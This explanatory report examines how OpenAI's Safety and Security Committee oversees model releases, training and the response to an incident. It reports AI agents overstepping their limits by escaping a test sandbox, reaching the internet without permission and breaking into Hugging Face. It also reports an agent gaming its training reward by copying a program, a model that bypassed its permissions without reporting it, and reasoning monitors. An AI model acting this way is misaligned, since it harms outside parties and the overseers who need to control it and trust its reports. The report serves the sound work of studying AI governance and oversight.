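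In principle, the mission-only rule should lead the three to the same answer whichever board they are acting for. Their two roles are more likely to conflict when members disagree about whether something is a safety question, since a director of the business may consider stockholders' interests on other matters. Such a director may also have approved the sales plan that a delay would disrupt, and has to keep working with colleagues who depend on it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI how directors manage these dual loyalties and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

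OpenAI and its critics also disagree about which directors are independent. OpenAI describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent in *Our structure*, a page that predates the newest appointments. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the business's directors to be independent. Not For Private Gain conceded that the business meets this requirement if only employees and managers fail the test, since Altman is the only employee or manager on its board. But all six directors with commercial ties sit on that board, so only three of its nine members would qualify if every such tie counted. The board can avoid that result by deciding that the ties are too small to matter, and Not For Private Gain wants it to publish the standard it uses.

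### OpenAI's case for overlapping boards and business experience

OpenAI argues that sharing directors lets the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because two boards with different members could give managers conflicting instructions, or spend weeks negotiating over a model that one of them wanted to stop. Directors who attend the business's meetings also hear early about its products and budgets, whereas a committee that learned of a launch only from a final briefing would have little time to object.

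But OpenAI's own arrangements weaken the argument about information. As an observer, Kolter can attend the business's board meetings and read the directors' papers but can't vote, and Christiano is an observer too. OpenAI could presumably give D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman the same status, which would keep them informed and remove their second set of duties. The business would then need other directors, and the risk of conflict between the boards would grow. CalMatters asked OpenAI in October 2025 for more detail on safeguards for the Foundation's independence, but OpenAI did not respond.

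OpenAI argued for directors with business experience when Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation praised them for combining ambitious innovation with "disciplined governance", and Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Vélez's bank, Nubank, has more than 135 million customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments to a possible stock-market listing in 2027, for which two bank chiefs would be an asset.

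Running a bank can also be good preparation for overseeing dangerous products. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, where his job included telling colleagues to take fewer risks even when they were making money. He sits on both boards, but OpenAI has not announced him as a member of the Safety and Security Committee.

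## What is the committee told before a model is released?

The committee learns about a new model mainly from the company that wants to release it. OpenAI promised the committee four regular sources of information in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gave the committee's chair access to the business's board, and the Preparedness Framework lets the committee require reports. Managers are involved in nearly all of these channels.

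| Source | What the committee can learn | Who chooses the content |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings before major releases | Results of safety evaluations | Company leaders |
| Regular technical reports | How current and future models perform in tests | Presumably managers, since their staff do the testing |
| Monitoring reports after release | How a model behaves once the public is using it | Presumably managers |
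| Meetings with safety and security staff | What the people closest to the tests think | Unclear, because OpenAI did not specify who picks the staff |
| The chair's access to the business's board | Whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything further it gets on AI safety and security | Managers and the business's directors |
| Reports the committee requires | Answers to its own questions | The committee picks the subject and managers write the answer |

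Paragraph 10 lets the chair, Zico Kolter, compare what managers tell the business's directors with what they tell the committee. If the directors hear in March that a model will launch in April, he can ask why the committee has not yet seen its test results. But paragraph 10 entitles him only to what those directors receive, so it gives him no right to hear about a failed test that managers keep from them.

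Requiring a report helps the committee only when members already suspect something. Nobody outside OpenAI knows, for example, whether its committee had heard about the containment failures that preceded the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face.

### The review of o1

OpenAI gave some detail about one review, of o1 in September 2024. The committee saw both the launch criteria and the test results, so members could ask whether the model had met the criteria and whether the criteria were strict enough.

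OpenAI did not disclose how long the committee members had to review the evidence, whether they saw records of individual tests or only totals, or whether they asked for changes. Much of the evidence was probably also public, since the company had published a system card for the preview version of o1 with results from its own tests and from outsiders who had tried to make the model misbehave.

Kolter gave sworn evidence about later reviews in May 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had often "asked for more data prior to final review", which had delayed some models. So the committee does a final review of at least some models, and has not always been satisfied with the evidence it first received. In the quoted answer, Kolter did not say what was missing.

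### How could members check a briefing?

Suppose managers tell the committee that a new model refused 99 percent of 2,000 dangerous requests about biology. The model answered the other 20, and those answers might be vague textbook material or usable laboratory instructions. One simple trick might have produced all of them. Members could find out by reading the raw results, meaning the requests, the model's answers and the testers' scores.

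The raw results would not show which tests the staff wanted to run but had no time for, so members would have to ask the testers. They might also want an outside evaluator to attack the model with different methods, since a company's own testers can all overlook the same weakness. Staff would have to read the 2,000 answers, because the directors have other careers.

The committee may already be able to get some of this through the Foundation. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the business must give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. These include advanced research, AI models and employees' time. The Foundation could presumably ask for an unreleased model and its test records on the committee's behalf. It is unknown whether the Foundation has ever done so.

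### Can safety staff speak freely to the committee?

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, Kolter told the court, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. He described several groups:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
- The preparedness team handles the Preparedness Framework.
- The alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values.
- The model policy team writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.
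- Other teams carry out investigations.

Kolter also answered questions about two teams that OpenAI had closed, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He said other teams were doing some of that research, but his answer does not make clear how much of it stopped.

These employees could tell the committee things that a briefing leaves out. But the business's managers decide whether they keep their jobs, which might discourage them from speaking up. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and the following week they wrote an open letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

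Developers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs that it plans to misbehave. This had become harder with Astra-class models, a problem relevant to anyone deciding whether to release Astra, and Tomek Korbak had helped look for the cause. Mikita Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he had discussed that work with board members and senior executives. The letter does not name the board members or state whether they sat on the committee.

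OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also said the breach went beyond what the letter described. The researchers had already denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms while it was still working out its policies.

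Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has kept the details of its investigation private. But the reason for the dismissals may matter less to the committee than what the remaining staff believe about it. Even a justified dismissal can make people cautious if they don't know what they could be dismissed for. The committee could reduce that fear by meeting staff without their managers. OpenAI has not disclosed whether managers attend the committee's meetings with staff.

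### What can outside assessors add?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine the company's work from the inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can talk to researchers and see source code, unfinished models, training and test data, and monitoring systems, depending on what they are studying. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

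More is public about Apollo's terms. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to work secretly against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

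Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Committee members can compare these reports with what managers have told them, which is better than relying entirely on the company's own tests. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but several researchers consider the actual terms much narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able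 to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said they can ask to speak to other employees.

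The programme also covers only part of what the committee needs to know before a release. OpenAI's initial assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. As described, none of the four projects tests whether the public version of a model would help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator hired by the committee could start with the claim in a briefing that members trusted least.

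### Does the committee have staff of its own?

When OpenAI announced its restructuring, Fortune (2025) quoted one of the company's sharpest critics as "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee "is actually able to hire staff". Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business. The Foundation had no chief executive of its own and had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The hires it announced were for grantmaking and general operations.

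The committee could still have help from lawyers or consultants whom OpenAI has never announced, or from employees borrowed from the business. Those employees would know the models well, but they would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they would later return to.

Under paragraph 13, if the business and the Foundation disagree about what support the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's full board decides. Managers therefore should not be able to leave the committee short of staff unless the board lets them. However, most of the board's members are also directors of the business, and the memorandum does not give the committee a budget or a right to hire.

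The support contract is private, so outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation asked for oversight staff and was turned down, or never asked. If it never asked, the fault lies with the Foundation. The evidence therefore supports a milder criticism of OpenAI than the "potentially noncompliant" rating that Not For Private Gain gave it on paragraph 13.

Not For Private Gain also pointed to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the business. Asked at the *Musk v. Altman* trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that the business "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The group took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the Foundation's duty to oversee the business. That may read too much into an answer about research staff, but it is odd that the chairman's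 description of the Foundation left out its safety committee's power.

### How much can part-time directors review?

OpenAI released six notable models in less than nine months:

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
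| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The average gap between releases was 53 days. OpenAI has not disclosed how much time the committee's members give to it. If each of the four members during this period spent two days a month on it, each would have had about three and a half days between releases, and together they would have had about 14 days for each model. Before GPT-5.4, they would have had just over seven days in total.

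The committee could not have spent all of that time on the next model, because it also receives monitoring reports on models already in use. The most important test results also tend to come shortly before launch, because staff can't test the final version of a model until it exists. However, OpenAI promised briefings only for "major" releases, and some of these six releases may not have counted.

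Directors arguably do not need to repeat the tests. They need to make sure that OpenAI has a sound process, that competent people followed it and that the summary reports the results honestly. Once members know the process, they can concentrate on what has changed since the last model. A day or two could be enough for a modest update, provided that someone independent checks the summaries from time to time. A thorough check can take much longer. Apollo's project took four months, more than twice the average gap between releases, so OpenAI could launch two more models before the team finished.

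Reviewing the process works less well when the process is new. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, two days before the release began. Members probably knew sooner, since the company had warned on 7 August that this might happen. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Preparedness Framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. Members therefore had no settled standard for judging measures such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights. They were also overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack during the same weeks.

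## Has the committee ever delayed a release?

The committee has delayed releases, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified in federal court on 12 May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Nobody has said publicly which models these were, how long they were delayed or what OpenAI changed before releasing them. OpenAI restricted one model and held back another later in 2026, but no reliable public evidence connects the committee to either decision.

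### What Kolter has said

In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, six months before he testified, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. The interview also ran in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?* His refusal is not evidence either way. He has to decline every time, because if he said "no" when nothing had happened, declining to answer would reveal that the committee had intervened.

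In the same article, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy group Encode, said nobody yet knew whether OpenAI's new safety commitments would be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper".

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* was the first real evidence of whether the committee had ever delayed a release. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, which Calvin co-signed, quoted him from the trial transcript as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter said that the committee's questions and data requests had held up models on many other occasions. According to the group, he also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

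In their live courtroom coverage, Lopatto and Field introduced this answer by saying that the committee had "formally delayed" releases. Kolter's own words were weaker, because requesting a delay does not by itself delay a release. However, he said that the data requests had caused delays "as well", which implies that OpenAI did hold the models back after the two formal requests. His "sort of" may be a habit of speech, or may mean that the committee has no fixed procedure for making a request.

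Kolter's sworn testimony deserves more weight than a company announcement because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can challenge a witness. But he leads the committee whose record he was describing, and evidence that it was active helped OpenAI answer Musk's charge that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. No other committee member has publicly confirmed his account.

OpenAI's published rules leave open whether managers wait for the final review to finish before releasing a model. Kolter's answer is the best available evidence that they sometimes do. If a request for data before that review delayed a model, managers must have been waiting for it.

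### What is missing from his account

Four facts would show how much the two formal requests mattered:

- **Which models the committee delayed.** Both requests came before 12 May 2026, which almost certainly rules out GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. The gaps between OpenAI's earlier releases do not help to identify the models, because a launch can slip for many reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
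- **How long they waited.** A weekend and a three-month delay would each count as one request.
- **Why the committee objected.** Kolter told the Associated Press that its concerns included hackers, biological weapons, the theft of model weights and harm to users' mental health. Any of these could have been the reason.
- **What OpenAI changed.** It might have retrained the model or added new monitoring. It might also have supplied a missing test result and released the same model a week later.

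If both requests came before the October 2025 restructuring, the committee has not yet made a formal request to OpenAI Group PBC under the contract that now supports its power.

Without these facts, the lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers have little reason to resist a request that delays them by a few days, but far more reason to resist one that would make OpenAI miss a launch it had promised to customers. Kolter's quoted answer does not show whether the committee has ever made the second kind of request, or whether managers argued with members before a request became formal.

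### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI itself announced the conditions for releasing GPT-6 Astra and gave the model's Critical rating as the reason. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the release began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get access over the following days.

At least one press report said that the committee had the final say over the release of OpenAI's new models, including Astra. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news item about Paul Christiano's appointment, gave no source for this claim. A technology outlet had uploaded the item to the portal's self-publishing service, and it carries a notice that the portal only provides storage space. The item may retell an English-language article, since TechCrunch published a story with a very similar headline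 on 9 September, the day of the appointment.

The OpenAI Foundation was more careful when it announced the same appointment. It said the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI" and did not mention Astra or any other release.

"Final say" is a fair, if loose, description of the committee's formal power, but it also suggests that the committee examined Astra and approved it. There is no public record of a vote, and no evidence that members asked for the restrictions. The company's own rules for Critical models required managers to strengthen the safeguards whether or not the committee asked. Christiano could not have taken part as a member because he joined the committee six days after the release began.

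### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do and did not report its work to users well enough.

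Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding laziness. For example, an AI agent repairing a program for a user may need a file it has no permission to open. A lazy agent gives up at once, while an overly persistent one gets around the restriction and may not report having done so. A good agent looks for another solution and asks the user if there is none. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI was not satisfied that it stayed within its limits.

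None of this is among the three dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI therefore seems to have held the model to a broader standard than its published thresholds. The committee has the authority to do the same, but the decision does not show that it did.

Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI acted on concerns its researchers had raised. Neither Beaumont nor CBS News mentioned the committee. Beaumont reported a delay, while CBS News reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model to the public.

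Managers had their own reasons to be cautious that week. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Any of these could have made a delay more attractive, whether or not the committee pressed for one.

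The lack of any mention of the committee doesn't prove that it stayed out of the decision. A company might prefer to announce a delay through its head of safety even if directors had asked for it. OpenAI later wrote about its caution that autumn, again in its own name. In the essay, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it said that the September pause in training had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and presented the pause as the company's own safety decision. On the evidence so far, the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra should be attributed to management and the researchers who raised the problem.

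### Why few formal requests can mean opposite things

Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model in April. At its last review, the committee rejected summary figures and asked for the full test records, so managers spend two extra weeks assembling the records before the next one. They discover a weakness, fix it and move the launch to May. The committee then approves the model the first time it meets to review it. The committee's power has delayed the release by a month, but a count of formal requests for delay would not include it.

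A committee would also make no formal request for a delay if its members received forty slides the afternoon before a launch, asked two polite questions and approved the model. A short list of refusals could therefore come from a committee that managers take very seriously or from one they hardly notice. The list could also be short because most new models are modest improvements on the previous one and gave members little to object to.

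Internal records could help to separate a committee that managers prepare for from one that approves whatever it sees:

| Record | If managers fix problems because they expect a refusal | If the committee approves whatever it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the release plan | Safeguards improve before the briefing, and staff give the committee as a reason | Plans change little, or change for unrelated reasons |
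| Briefing and launch dates | The schedule leaves time for a second review | Briefings come just before a launch date that managers have already fixed |
| Evidence given to members | Includes failed tests and staff doubts | Consists mostly of favourable totals |
| Minutes of meetings | Members ask detailed questions and follow up on the answers | Members ask little and rarely return to a subject |
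| Problems found after release | Earlier test results gave little warning of them | Some were visible in results that members had already seen |

The drafts would probably be the most useful. Minutes alone could mislead, because a short meeting may mean managers had already answered every question the committee was likely to ask. Messages in which staff discuss what the committee will accept would be stronger evidence that its power affects their work.

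GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, would be a good case to examine. Not For Private Gain noted that some critics claim its release broke California's AI safety laws. If the committee reviewed that model, its records should show whether members knew that OpenAI's compliance was disputable and what they asked about it. The claim remains unproven, and the committee may have had good reasons to allow the release.

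The *OpenAI Report Card* took the harshest view, that the committee "technically exists on paper". Kolter's testimony is a good reason to reject the strongest form of this claim, since a committee with no practical influence would not have held up any models. The *Report Card* also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team just before the July cyberattack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI also cut back the team's testing, managers would be less able to find problems before the committee did, which would weaken the more flattering explanation for the low number of requests. But OpenAI could have moved the team's people and work elsewhere.

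### Two requests in twenty months

The committee made two formal requests for a delay in the just under twenty months between OpenAI's announcement of the independent committee in September 2024 and Kolter's testimony. Whether that is a small number depends on how many models it reviewed. If each request concerned a different model, the committee asked for a delay in 40 percent of cases if it reviewed five models, which would make it a demanding reviewer, but in only 5 percent if it reviewed forty.

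OpenAI released four notable models between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, or about one every 44 days. At that pace, it would have released about 14 over the whole period, and the committee would have formally objected to about one in seven. This rough estimate could be far off, because OpenAI may have released models at a different pace in 2024 and early 2025, and the committee may not review every release.

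Even if the count of 14 reviews is exact, two objections are too few to estimate well how likely the committee is to object to the next model. If the reviews are independent and each has the same chance of an objection, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for that chance runs from about 2 percent to 43 percent.

Kolter spoke of two "times", which may not mean two models, because one request could have covered several models or both requests could have concerned the same one. The count also leaves out the delays that followed requests for data, which he said were more common. A measure of the committee's effect on OpenAI's schedule would have to include those delays.

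A higher rate of delays would not necessarily be better, because it could mean either that members were strict or that managers kept bringing them models that were not ready. A rate that started high and then fell might mean that managers had learned what the committee expected, or that members had grown tired of objecting.

### Will OpenAI's annual report settle the matter?

In paragraph 17 of the California memorandum, OpenAI Group PBC agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Because the restructuring took effect in late October 2025, Not For Private Gain expected the first report in the autumn of 2026. None appears to have come out by the end of November. It is debatable whether OpenAI is late, because "at least annually" does not fix a date for the first report.

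The commitment also applies to the business, not to the Foundation or its committee, and it concerns progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could probably satisfy it without mentioning the committee. Not For Private Gain predicted that charitable giving would feature prominently, since it is the part of the nonprofit's work that the company has been most willing to discuss.

The group asked OpenAI to explain in the report when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed a release. It also wanted to know what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and whether members had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It asked for specific figures on the committee's resources that outsiders could compare from year to year, instead of a general description of the support the committee receives.

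OpenAI can reasonably object to publishing everything. A detailed account of why the committee stopped a model could show attackers where its safeguards were weak, and members might speak less frankly if they expected the public to read their minutes. OpenAI could avoid both problems by publishing only the number of models the committee reviewed, the number it delayed and the length of each delay, without naming any of the models. Those figures would show outsiders how often the committee delays a release and provide some of the verifiable evidence that Christiano called for when he joined.

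### Courts and regulators

The lawsuit California filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack may reveal more. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The Foundation is also a defendant, so the California Attorney General's Office could demand the committee's papers as evidence. However, the case concerns testing, not the release of a finished model, and a judge could agree to keep sensitive documents sealed.

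The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also served OpenAI with a formal demand for documents on 14 October. The demand covers safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, so it could include material that managers prepared for the committee. The agency generally keeps investigation material confidential unless it brings a case. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI are less likely to help show whether the committee has delayed a release, because their projects do not cover directors' decisions.

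## Does the committee's oversight reach training and internal testing?

On paper, the committee oversees both how OpenAI develops models and how it releases them. It is unclear whether it can stop a training run or an internal test, because the strongest power OpenAI has publicly confirmed is the power to halt a release. The cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026 arose from activity that the committee may not have had the power to stop. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, so the committee would have had no launch to delay.

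### Why a check at release can come too late

A model can be more dangerous during testing than after its release. To learn the worst a model could do, OpenAI tests it without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the filters that block cyberattacks in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

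The filters had to be off because the test was meant to show what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they escaped from it.

Training can also teach a model bad habits long before anyone reviews it for release. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the July attack that the agents behind it had also trained during weeks when they could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. If directors first hear of such habits at the final review, they may have to choose between a long delay to retrain the model and releasing a flawed one.

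### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI staff noticed the first signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done. The first three columns below are based on OpenAI's accounts, and the last column is a judgement about what the committee could have done with the same information. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of these events before OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

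| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did | What the committee could have done, if told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet without permission | One team noticed in late May | Asked for an explanation and better monitoring, with about six weeks to spare |
| 27 June | Set off an alert by probing the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the test "was not required" | Little that day, though it could have questioned the advice afterwards |
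| 4–7 July | Crashed an internal service after taking administrator control of it | Took the service offline, closed the gaps they had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | Asked for proof that the sandbox was secure before tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack | Nothing, because managers did not know either |
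| 16–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, after it disclosed the attack, and found evidence of their own agents' role on 20 July | Pressed for a wider halt once the link was clear |

The advice of 27 June may have looked better that day than it does in hindsight. The on-call staff were watching a hacking test, in which some hacking is normal. But they had also discovered that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and this was not widely shared. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. A committee that depends on managers' briefings could hardly have learned what those leaders did not know. It might have heard directly from safety staff if one of its meetings with them fell in those weeks.

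The restart on 7 July was the decision that most needed an independent check. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of one of its own systems. Staff had blocked the route the agents used, removed shared passwords and reported the flaw to the software's maker, so they had some reason to think the danger had passed. But they had not worked out why the agents were looking for security weaknesses. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. A director with no stake in the testing schedule might have asked for that explanation before agreeing to a restart, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether any director knew of the plan.

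The committee may have had another chance to intervene that week, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, two days after the tests resumed. If the committee reviewed that release, its members were probably assessing the model while OpenAI was dealing with agents that had escaped their test environment. They could have used their power over the release to demand answers about the tests. It is unknown whether managers mentioned the escapes in their briefing.

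Better monitoring would probably have helped more than a committee vote. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimated that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved the software's detection of exactly the behaviour seen in the incident. Even so, a standing order from the committee to monitor every such test would have worked at any hour, without members having to meet.

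### The committee's part in the investigation

OpenAI wrote in its 21 July announcement that it was regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls in its research systems and their impact. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was investigating "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go over the finished review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

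The technical report, published on 26 August, contains no finding, recommendation or objection from the committee. At the end of the report, OpenAI stated that its usual safety governance had covered the investigation and the repairs, and then described the committee's role in general terms. The company's shorter account, published the same day, does not mention the committee. "Oversight" could therefore mean that members sent the plan back for improvement, or only that they listened to presentations.

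The committee's own conduct may also be in question. If managers told it about the failures in May and June and it did nothing, its inaction is part of what went wrong. If they told it nothing, an investigator should ask why. In September, Not For Private Gain did not know which of these had happened. OpenAI confined its report to technical lessons and said that a separate review of how staff had responded to the warnings was still under way. That review would be the natural place to explain what the committee was told and what it did, but OpenAI did not promise to publish it.

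OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It has not announced a role for the committee in any of these decisions. It makes sense to leave the committee out of emergency decisions. After the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. Five part-time directors could not meet that fast. But they could review a restart after a serious failure, because the company can wait a few days for a meeting.

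### Who ordered the training pauses?

OpenAI slowed its own research in several steps after the attack:

- **From 20 July.** It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed work to resume case by case.
- **25 July.** It stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the attack, along with models derived from it.
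- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
- **18 August.** It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold.

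Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development work over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although it said the attack had underlined their urgency.

None of these announcements names the person or body that ordered a pause. The teams handling the July incident reported regularly to executive leadership, which suggests managers made the decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. The committee probably knew about the earliest restrictions too, because OpenAI was briefing it on the new controls. But this is weak evidence that members asked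 for them.

An overseer might also have wanted to settle whether the partial pause in August complied with the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls, while some Astra training and testing continued. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating and that it introduced the controls immediately. There is no public record of the committee taking a position.

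The public also does not know who judged that OpenAI had enough evidence to end the pause. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run two days later, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI may well have had the evidence by then.

OpenAI has presented the September pause in training as its own decision. The evidence suggests that managers ordered the pauses in both months, though the committee may have pressed for them in private.

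### Can the committee stop a training run?

The restructuring agreements support two answers. The broad reading is based on paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" and an approval right over related safety and security actions. Developing a model means training and testing it, so the approval right should cover both. Not For Private Gain leans this way, arguing that the attorneys general had obtained commitments about "precisely these types of decisions", including how to test and supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume work after a failure. On this reading, the committee could have blocked the restarts of 7 July and 28 August.

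The narrow reading starts from paragraph 11, where the strongest measure listed is halting a release. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the parties would also have listed stopping training if they had wanted directors to have that power. Past practice supports this reading too, since the only interventions Kolter has described in public were delays to models awaiting release.

Even the narrow reading leaves the committee with considerable power inside the company. Paragraph 11 lets it require "mitigation measures", and an order to monitor every cyber test is a milder measure than halting a release. If the committee had issued that order in June, managers would have had to postpone ExploitGym until the monitoring was ready, even without an order to stop the test. Such orders can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work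 it monitors. But the rule that directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone is not limited to releases, so they could not refuse the expense just to protect stockholders' returns.

The committee can therefore clearly ask about training and can probably require precautions during it. Its power to cancel a training run remains doubtful as long as the contract behind the approval right is private.

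### How OpenAI's two frameworks treat internal use

OpenAI's two sets of published safety rules differ most on models that stay inside the company.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Compliance with Californian and European law |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight |
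| Rules during development | Security controls from the High threshold; a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Development and internal use may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| The committee's part | Oversees leadership's decisions on safeguards | Receives material changes to the framework "for oversight" |

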